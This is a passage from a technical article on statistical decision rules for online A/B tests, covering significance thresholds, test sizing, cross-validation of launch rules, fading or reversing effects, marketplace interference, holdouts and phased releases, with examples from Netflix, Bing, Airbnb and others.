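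They then calculated the Bayes risk of many cut-offs on the observed lift, assuming no launch cost. At a standard error of 0.3, the median for eBay's tests, the best cut-off was 0.04, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.45. With the fitted prior, that cut-off gains an average of 0.072 points of lift per experiment, and the 0.05 rule gains 0.048. The 0.05 rule keeps two-thirds of the available gain, compared with half in the running example, because more of eBay's gain comes from large lifts that exceed both cut-offs.

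These figures count every test as a new idea, so they ignore the repeated testing of modified features, which might justify a strict threshold. Goldberg and Johndrow found that 99% of features went through at most nine tests in the year. Dividing 0.45 by nine gives 0.05, so the conventional threshold would be a reasonable correction for nine attempts but a harsh one for the many features tested only once or twice.

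Goldberg and Johndrow's better answer pools all the results for a feature, weighting each by its precision. If the modifications make no difference to the true lift, the best cut-off for a feature with a single test is a p-value of 0.46, almost the same as before. At a standard error of 0.3, that cut-off is an observed lift of about 0.03. The paper gives 0.09, which is the cut-off in standard errors. They found some evidence that modifications bring a small improvement on average, so full pooling is slightly too pessimistic about later versions.

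### Many small tests or a few large ones

A programme's return also depends on how it divides its users between experiments. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best division depends on whether most of the gain comes from typical changes or from rare, very large successes. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a short argument for where the boundary between these two cases lies.

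Suppose the density of large true effects $\theta$ falls in proportion to $\theta^{-(\kappa+1)}$, where a smaller tail coefficient $\kappa$ means heavier tails. A firm runs small tests and launches only changes whose estimates are, say, five standard errors above the average. It will then catch almost every change whose true effect is more than about seven standard errors above it. With $n$ users and a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$, the value of a test is roughly proportional to

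$$\int_{7s/\sqrt n}^{\infty}\theta\cdot\theta^{-(\kappa+1)}\,d\theta\;\propto\;n^{(\kappa-1)/2}$$

The value of one more user is the derivative of this, which is proportional to $n^{(\kappa-3)/2}$. If $\kappa$ is below 3, each extra user in a test is worth less than the one before, so the firm should test every idea on a small sample, which is enough to reveal the enormous successes that account for most of the gain. If $\kappa$ is above 3, a very small test is nearly worthless because its result can't outweigh the prior, and each extra user is at first worth more than the one before. A firm with few users should then concentrate them on a few ideas. With enough users, it can test more ideas and still give each an adequate sample.

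Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail coefficient from 1,466 experiments on Bing, with about 20 million users each. It was 1.15, far below 3, for the main metric, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. According to the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the paper found that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. In the draft's calculations, a test with one million users captures 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gain by 18.5%.

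The last figure assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. This is plausible at Bing, where some areas rejected about 20% of ideas after offline checks that predicted online results poorly. A more serious concern is that faulty experiments also produce extreme results, which look like heavy tails. Azevedo and colleagues removed every test with signs of trouble, but they couldn't rule out undetected errors. The result also depends on the metric. For two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, the tail coefficients were about 4, which favours large tests when users are scarce.

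Small tests can be better even with a normal prior, as Sudijono and colleagues found at Netflix. The running example shows why, and how much the result depends on launch costs. The table gives the expected total gain from splitting the example's 3.04 million users equally among different numbers of tests and using the best launch rule in each case.

| Number of tests | Standard error of each | Total gain, free launches | Total gain, launch cost 0.20 |
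|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.079 | less than 0.001 |
| 50 | 3.54 | 0.010 | less than 0.001 |

When launching is free, five small tests earn 56% more than one large test, provided the company has five equally good ideas. Fifty tests are too many, since each is too noisy to overcome the pessimistic prior. When a launch costs 0.20, the single test earns more than four times as much as the five small ones, because small tests rarely provide enough evidence that a change is worth the launch cost.

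### Three programmes at Netflix

Sudijono and colleagues fitted normal priors to three Netflix experimentation programmes. For one of them, assuming 250 million available users and no costs, the best plan was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did, each with far fewer than the usual several million users. For a test of five million users, the best p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05.

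In their simulations, the usual significance rule lost up to nearly 80% of the return. This figure overstates the loss from a one-sided threshold of 0.05, because the simulated rule required an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is a one-sided threshold of 0.025. In the running example, a 0.05 threshold loses 52% of the possible gain and a 0.025 threshold loses 66%.

For the Netflix programme, p < 0.05 becomes the best rule with either the extreme aversion to harm described earlier or a launch cost about nine times the size of the average true effect. Sudijono and colleagues also checked whether adding a cost for each test would make larger tests preferable. Even at ten times a cost they describe as economically significant, the best number of tests was several times the current one. But this check didn't include a cost for launches, which is what makes small tests unprofitable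 in the table above. The analysis alone is therefore not enough reason for a company with expensive launches to run many small tests.

They also found that adding users brings rapidly diminishing returns, while testing more ideas remains valuable for much longer, as long as the quality of the ideas holds up. When the three programmes shared 250 million users, the best split was 112, 89 and 49 million, so even the weakest programme got a substantial share. If the ideas are incompatible and the company can launch only one, the best number of tests is much smaller.

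### Testing launch rules on past experiments

The gains calculated for eBay, Bing and Netflix all depend on a fitted prior, which is used both to choose the best rule and to score it, so if the prior is wrong, the score is wrong. A company can instead apply several rules to its past experiments and compare what they would have earned. Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, argue for this approach in Amazon's supply chain, where they found the 0.05 rule "far from optimal".

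Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe how Netflix does it. Their method, cross-validation, avoids the winner's curse by never using the same users to choose a version and to measure its effect:

1. Split the users in each experiment at random into several equal groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and apply the launch rule to the others.
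3. Measure the chosen version's result in the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average the results over all folds and experiments.

Luck that helped a version win in step 2 doesn't carry over to step 3. But cross-validation usually makes the rule look slightly worse than it is, because each decision uses less data than it would in practice. With ten folds, each decision uses 90% of the users. In the running example, the rule that launches every change with a positive estimate has a true return of 5.5 per 100 experiments. Cross-validation would give 3.3 on average with two folds and 5.1 with ten, whereas the raw sum is 20.9. Chou and colleagues recommend checking whether the answer changes as the number of folds rises.

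The correction is especially important when a company decides by one metric to improve another. People who click more also tend to stay longer, so a group that happens by chance to contain many enthusiastic users will score well on both metrics. A naive total then makes clickbait appear to improve retention. In Chou and colleagues' simulations, the naive method ranked a bad stand-in metric above a good one when tests were small, while cross-validation ranked the good one higher at every test size.

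They applied the method to 123 past tests of changes to Netflix's product, such as improvements to recommendations. The existing rule was to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in an established stand-in metric. One new rule was to do the same with a newly developed metric. A second was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new metric, provided that either metric showed a significant gain. The second new rule was far ahead of the first in the naive totals, but the two looked about equal under cross-validation.

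Chou and colleagues estimate that the either-metric rule would have raised the cumulative return on Netflix's main business metric by 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of folds. If these are two-sided, a 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 70%. The rule was also the best of several they tried, so its estimated gain may be partly luck. Although the result would have failed the usual significance test, Netflix chose by expected loss and adopted the rule, because the possible gain was large and the drawbacks of switching were modest.

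The study evaluates launch rules in general, and all three that it reports require statistical significance. The improvement came mainly from a better metric. The 33% figure therefore does not estimate what a company would gain by replacing significance with posterior expected loss. A company could measure that gain with the same method if it fitted the prior without using the folds set aside for scoring.

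### The case for stricter thresholds

Kohavi and Chen (2024), in *False Positives in A/B Tests*, reach the opposite conclusion from Sudijono and colleagues. They argue that false positives are expensive in many kinds of software, and that the 0.05 threshold lets through too many because only about 10–20% of experiments succeed. They propose extending selected experiments before deciding, which reduces false positives and raises power with only a small increase in running time.

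Their argument concerns the share of declared winners that have no real effect, often called the false positive risk. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of useless changes that a rule declares better. Kohavi (2022) lists the risk for companies with different success rates: 5.9% at Microsoft, where a third of experiments succeed, 15% at Bing, where 15% do, and 22% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, where 10% do. These figures match a calculation in which 2.5% of useless changes and 80% of good ones pass the test. With a success rate of 10%,

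$$\frac{0.025\times0.90}{0.025\times0.90+0.80\times0.10}=0.22$$

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* supports this with data from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. About 70% of the effects were zero, and between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. Kohavi, quoted on the testing company Convert's page *Type I Error (False Positive)*, recommends lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, repeating tests with borderline results and combining the data. If power stays at 80%, the lower threshold would reduce the risk that a significant result is false from 22% to about 3%, but would require about 70% more users per test.

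A launch can be worthwhile even when the false positive risk is high. Suppose 10% of changes have a real effect, 2.8 standard errors in size, and the rest have no effect. A result that just passes a two-sided 0.05 test then has a 65% chance of being a false positive. Its expected lift is still 35% of a real effect, so launching would be worthwhile if it cost nothing. The 0.05 threshold is best if a launch costs 35% of what a successful change gains, and the 0.005 threshold is best if it costs 85%. If the unsuccessful changes do some harm, smaller launch costs would justify the same thresholds.

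The two sides also describe unsuccessful changes differently. Kohavi's calculation gives them no effect, while the Netflix priors give them small effects in either direction. In the running example, 40% of changes help, but only 7.5% pass a one-sided 0.05 test, and 13% of those winners would do harm. Someone who assumed 80% power and exact zeros would infer from the 7.5% pass rate that 3% of changes work and that 64% of the winners are false positives. A low rate of significant results can therefore mean that few ideas work, or that many work but the tests are too small to detect them.

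Azevedo and colleagues (2019) show that the size of the launch cost matters even more. They calculated the best cut-off for the heavy-tailed Bing prior discussed earlier. The table compares their results with those for a normal prior that roughly matches the Bing data.

| Launch cost, in points of lift | Cut-off with heavy-tailed prior | Cut-off with normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 standard errors (p = 0.32) | 0.08 standard errors (p = 0.47) |
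| 0.01 | 2.39 standard errors (p = 0.0085) | 1.20 standard errors (p = 0.11) |
| 0.05 | 3.61 standard errors (p = 0.00015) | 5.69 standard errors (p < 0.00001) |

With heavy tails, even a small launch cost requires a strict threshold, because most moderately good results come from changes that do almost nothing. Kohavi's threshold of 0.005, if two-sided, is a cut-off of 2.81 standard errors, which would be right for a launch cost somewhat above 0.01. If a 1% gain is worth $100 million a year to Bing, that cost is somewhat over $1 million a year, while a threshold of 0.05 would be best at roughly $400,000 a year. Both sides could therefore be right about different launches on the same product, with a lenient threshold for a new shade of blue and a strict one for a feature that needs its own team of engineers.

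Chou and colleagues suggest that companies settle the argument by testing different thresholds on their own past experiments, with costs included. This would help, but even a 33% improvement remained uncertain with 123 tests, so detecting smaller differences between thresholds would take many more. Their method also assumes that launching one change does not affect later experiments. If a false positive does most of its harm by leading a team to pursue more ideas of the same kind, cross-validation on past tests would miss that harm.

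## When the effect after launch differs from the effect measured

The launch rule averages the loss over a posterior for the effect in the experiment. But the company's loss depends on the effect after launch, when every user has the change and keeps it for months or years. Ng and Imbens treat the two effects as the same quantity, and most of the rules described so far rely on the same assumption.

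A standard error measures only sampling noise, so it can be small even when the effect after launch differs from the effect measured. With a hundred times as many users, the running example's standard error would be 0.05, and an observed lift of 0.60 would give a 95% posterior interval from 0.49 to 0.69. If the lift then faded to 0.10 within three months, the company would have a very precise estimate of the lift during the experiment, but not of the later lift it needs for the launch decision.

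### Effects that fade, grow or reverse

Some users try a feature because it is new and soon lose interest. Others take weeks to notice a change or adjust to it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of both from published studies and a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

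Changes to content ranking on social media take about a month to reach half of their long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, only 28% of it has appeared by day 14.

A few effects change sign over time. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and was shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but after three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group.

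Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare outside a few areas, such as content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, though this is a strict definition of a reversal because both results must be significant. The evidence is also selective, because companies usually end tests with very large effects early and reserve long tests for their most important changes. As a result, nobody knows how the effect of an ordinary change develops over time.

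### Short-term proxies for a long-term goal

A company that cares about retention or annual revenue usually has to decide using a metric it can measure sooner. Chou and colleagues warn that a change can raise this proxy without raising the goal, even when the two are strongly correlated. For example, users who are active on day 7 may also tend to be active on day 60, but a team could increase activity on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days, without giving users any more reason to stay.

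Averages over active users can also mislead when a change drives some users away, as *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out. Suppose 100 users make 10 clicks each. If a change drives away five of them and the rest make 10.3 clicks each, clicks per active user rise by 3%, but total clicks fall by about 2%.

The simplest proxy is an early measurement of the goal itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested this on 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 versions. They predicted the effect on day 63 from the same outcome over the first 14 days, and reached the same statistical conclusion as with the day-63 data about 95% of the time. This figure makes the proxy look better than it is if most versions had no significant effect at either date. The early prediction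 missed as many as 35% of the versions that would have been launched based on the day-63 data.

More elaborate methods combine several early metrics into a "surrogate index" that predicts the long-term outcome. The standard version assumes that the change affects the long-term outcome only through those early metrics. A permanent change breaks this assumption because it keeps affecting users after the test. The index's confidence interval also tends to be too narrow because it omits the error from a wrong prediction model. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

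### Interference between treated and untreated users

If Airbnb charges some hosts a higher fee and they raise their prices, guests may book a nearby listing in the control group instead. The comparison then counts each diverted booking twice, as a loss for the treated listing and a gain for the control listing. After a full launch, the nearby listing has the higher fee too, so fewer guests switch and the true effect is smaller than the measured one.

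In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (2025), Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured this bias by running two designs at once. They grouped similar Airbnb listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned listings individually to the higher or lower fee. In the rest, they assigned whole clusters, so that close competitors usually had the same fee. The first design showed a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. Interference accounted for at least 19.76% of this loss, which implies a true loss of at most 0.277. The true loss could be smaller because some guests also switch between clusters.

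The bias can be much larger when the groups share a fixed resource. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites a study of tests with shared budgets in which the bias reached 230% of the effect size. Fully separating the two groups removes the competition between them, but it has a measurable drawback.

Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *When Does Interference Matter?* that a biased estimate does not always lead to a bad decision. They model a marketplace with limited stock and a change that either raises the chance of a booking at every stock level or lowers it at every level. In this case, the ordinary significance test has the correct false positive rate and more power than a test based on an unbiased estimate, because removing the bias adds a lot of noise. But the ordinary test can fail badly if the change raises bookings when stock is plentiful and lowers them when it is scarce, as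 a new pricing rule might.

Their result concerns significance tests, but the linear launch rule has a similar property. Suppose interference inflates every measured lift on a product, so that the true lift is always 80% of it. The past lifts used to set the prior are inflated in the same proportion, so correcting for interference lowers the posterior mean in the running example from 0.173 to 0.139. A free launch is still worthwhile, but with a launch cost of 0.15, the correction changes the decision from launch to roll-back. Johari and colleagues likewise consider an unbiased estimate essential when a company weighs the benefit of a change against its cost.

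### Changes in users and season

A short test over-represents frequent users. If visits occur at random, a two-week test includes 86% of the people who visit once a week on average, but only 21% of those who visit once every two months. A feature that helps regulars and confuses occasional visitors will therefore look better in the test than it is. The mix of users also changes after launch as new customers arrive.

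Airbnb found that a short pricing test can also measure an effect with the wrong sign, because the best price for a night depends on how far ahead guests book it. For example, if a rule charges more at first and less near the date, a short test will record the lost early bookings but may end before the unsold nights have had a chance to sell. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

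Ordinary seasonal swings are less of a problem because they affect both groups. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found that treatment effects varied much less from day to day than the metrics themselves. But it measured both kinds of variation as a share of the control average. On that scale, losing a 1% effect is a change of only one percentage point, which is small compared with a 10% seasonal swing but still enough to reverse a launch decision.

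### Adding a bias term to the posterior

A company can include these gaps in the decision by treating the difference between the two effects as another unknown. Let $\theta_L$ be the effect after launch and $\eta$ the bias, with mean $m_\eta$ and standard deviation $\tau_\eta$. If the bias is normal and independent of the measured effect, then

$$\theta_L=\theta+\eta,\qquad \theta_L\mid x\sim N\!\left(m_1+m_\eta,\;\tau_1^2+\tau_\eta^2\right)$$

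Suppose that effects on the running example's product usually fade a little, so that the bias has a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The posterior for the effect after launch then has

$$\text{mean}=0.173-0.10=0.073,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{0.312^2+0.30^2}=0.433$$

The company adds the bias after combining the prior with the data, because both describe effects during tests. The next table shows the influence of the bias's mean and spread separately. The last column applies to a company that adds a penalty $b$ to each unit of harm.

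| Bias included | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected harm | Linear rule: launch if cost is below | Loss-averse rule, free launch: launch if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.312 | 0.057 | 0.173 | 3.05 |
| Mean −0.10 only | 0.073 | 0.312 | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation 0.30 only | 0.173 | 0.433 | 0.100 | 0.173 | 1.73 |
| Both | 0.073 | 0.433 | 0.139 | 0.073 | 0.53 |

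Under the linear rule, which depends only on the mean, a company would still launch if launching were free, but no longer if it cost 0.10. Under the loss-averse rule, which also depends on the spread, a company that counts harm double ($b=1$) would launch if it ignored the bias but roll back if it accounted for the bias.

Adding users cannot remove this uncertainty, since even a test of unlimited size would leave a standard deviation of 0.30. In the large test with a standard error of 0.05, the bias widens the 95% interval from 0.49–0.69 to between −0.11 and 1.08. A company that wants to reduce this uncertainty should run a longer test or one with a different design.

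A company can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the bias from past experiments that ran for a long time. Suppose that in 50 such experiments the late estimate was on average 0.10 below the early one, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.50. If sampling noise alone would give these differences a standard deviation of 0.40, the bias has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.50^2-0.40^2}=0.30$. The estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.07, and if the company keeps only promising changes running, the sample will not represent its other changes.

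Hartog and colleagues predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its daily effects over 20 days. They find past experiments with similar early effects and fit a regression to those. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the relationship between early and late effects differed significantly between the 50 closest matches and the rest. This suggests that a single bias term for a whole archive is too crude.

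A regression also helps when the bias depends on the size of the effect. Pinterest's badges kept about 36% of their initial effect. Such fading reduces the benefit of a good change but never makes the change harmful, so subtracting a fixed amount would be wrong. A more general model is $\theta_L=a+r\theta+\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the share of the early effect that lasts, $a$ is a constant shift and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. With $a=0$ and $r=0.36$, the running example's mean falls to 0.062, which still justifies a free launch.

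### When the company can undo a launch

The calculations so far assume that a launch is permanent. If the company can undo it, a harmful change does damage only until someone notices, and the expected loss of launching falls. Let $f$ be the fraction of the change's useful life that passes before the company reviews it, and $V$ the value of the information available by then. With a one-off launch cost $c$ and no cost of undoing,

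$$\rho(\text{launch}\mid x)=c-m_L-(1-f)\,V$$

where $m_L$ is the posterior mean of the effect after launch. If the review revealed the true effect exactly, $V$ would equal the expected harm, 0.139 in the example with bias. After a quarter of the change's life, the option to undo would then be worth $0.75\times0.139=0.104$.

Real reviews are less informative, and without an untreated group the company may learn almost nothing. To keep such a group, it can use a holdout, a random set of customers who stay on the old version after launch. Suppose the company has 20 million customers and holds out one million. Comparing them with the rest gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.45, and the formula for the value of another sample gives $V = 0.087$. The option is then worth 0.065, while the holdout's members miss only about 0.001 in benefits. With a launch cost of 0.10, a permanent launch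 would lose 0.027 on average, but one that the company can undo would gain 0.037.

The holdout's value depends on the harm appearing early enough to act on. Facebook's experiment with quality filters looked good after a month, so a review at that point would have approved a harmful change. YouTube's ranking change was good, but an early review would have rolled it back. When an effect reverses, the holdout has to last until the reversal, and by then the company may have lost much of what it wanted to protect.

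Some harm also remains after the company restores the old version. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a reminder to sleep on a short-video platform. The reminder was supposed to reduce late-night use but raised it by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The recommendation algorithm had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and kept basing its recommendations on that behaviour. If half of a change's effect outlasts its removal, the option to undo is worth half as much. If none of the harm can be reversed, as when customers never return, the option is worth nothing and the original expected loss applies.

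Long holdouts also have practical drawbacks. Engineers must maintain two versions, and Sigerson and colleagues report that companies often add new features to the treated group during the holdout. The holdout then measures the combined effect of all the features, which helps little in deciding whether to roll back one of them.

### Gradual release within a loss budget

A company can also limit harm before the launch decision. In a phased release, it gives the change to a small share of users and raises that share in stages. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule for app updates, and Google Play lets developers set their own. A slower schedule exposes fewer users to a bad change but delays a good one.

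Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that raises the share as fast as a loss budget allows. The company sets a budget $B$, which is a negative number, and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. Let $Y_{i,t}(1)$ be user $i$'s outcome at stage $t$ with the change and $Y_{i,t}(0)$ the outcome without it. The total effect on treated users over $T$ stages, and the constraint on it, are

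$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{i\ \text{treated at}\ t}\big(Y_{i,t}(1)-Y_{i,t}(0)\big),\qquad P(R_T\le B)\le\delta$$

Nobody observes what treated users would have done without the change, so the algorithm has to estimate how much of the budget is left. At each stage it works as follows:

1. Update the posteriors for the average outcome with and without the change, using all earlier stages.
2. For each possible number of treated users, $m$, predict the cumulative effect at the end of the stage. With normal outcomes this prediction is also normal.
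3. Choose the largest $m$, up to half of the users at that stage, for which the probability of exceeding the budget is at most $\Delta_t$, the stage's share of the risk. A quadratic equation gives the answer directly.
4. If no number qualifies, treat nobody. Otherwise, run the stage and repeat.

Each stage multiplies the probability of still being within budget by at least $1-\Delta_t$. To meet the overall guarantee, the company therefore sets the stage limits so that the product of these factors is at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$ and ten stages with equal limits, each $\Delta_t$ is 0.51%.

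At the first stage, the predicted effect on $m$ users has mean $m\mu$ and variance $m^2\tau^2+m(s_1^2+s_0^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\tau$ are the prior mean and standard deviation of the effect per user, and $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the variances of individual outcomes. With the running example's prior and 5% conversion rate, a budget of 500 lost purchases and a first-stage risk of 1%, the algorithm would start with about 386,000 treated users. With a prior ten times as wide, it would start with about 95,000, because a very harmful change would be more plausible.

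Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases of ten stages with 500 users each. With a constant effect, the change exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of releases, below the permitted 5%, even when outcomes were far from normally distributed. The 5% limit did not hold when the effect worsened at every stage, because the algorithm predicts each stage from the earlier ones. Li and colleagues also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual data were private. When the budget was suitable and part of it was saved for later stages, the algorithm's schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen. This shows that the method can reproduce a cautious human schedule, but not that it would have produced a better result.

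A loss budget also differs from expected loss because it doesn't distinguish a loss slightly over the budget from one ten times as large, and it doesn't count the loss from delaying a good change. It is best suited to limiting the damage from bugs while the company collects data. Once half of the users have the change, the company still has to compare the expected losses of launching and rolling back.

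The guarantee assumes that users do not affect one another and that the effect doesn't worsen over time, so it offers little protection against two of the gaps described above. Harm like that from Facebook's missing quality filters would probably go undetected at every stage of a two-week release. Interference can also hide harm. A change that helps drivers win rides from others looks good for drivers when only 1% of them have it, but the gain disappears when all drivers do.

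*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) addresses interference directly, using the example of a ride-hailing company that offers drivers incentives to work in certain zones. The incentives may draw drivers away from neighbouring zones where riders already wait longest. The method calculates the largest bias that interference could cause, given assumptions about how smoothly outcomes respond to treatment in nearby zones, rather than giving the bias a probability distribution. It then subtracts this bias and a margin for sampling noise from the estimated effect on the underserved zones. If no plan passes the guardrail after this adjustment, the company keeps its existing policy.

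Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulator built from 3.1 million New York trips. When the harm fell only on underserved zones, 0.06% of the plans it selected broke the limit on harm, compared with 16% for a rule based on the point estimates alone. To keep violations this rare, the method selected no plan in about a quarter of the simulations. The protection can fail if incentives affect zones that the model treats as unconnected.
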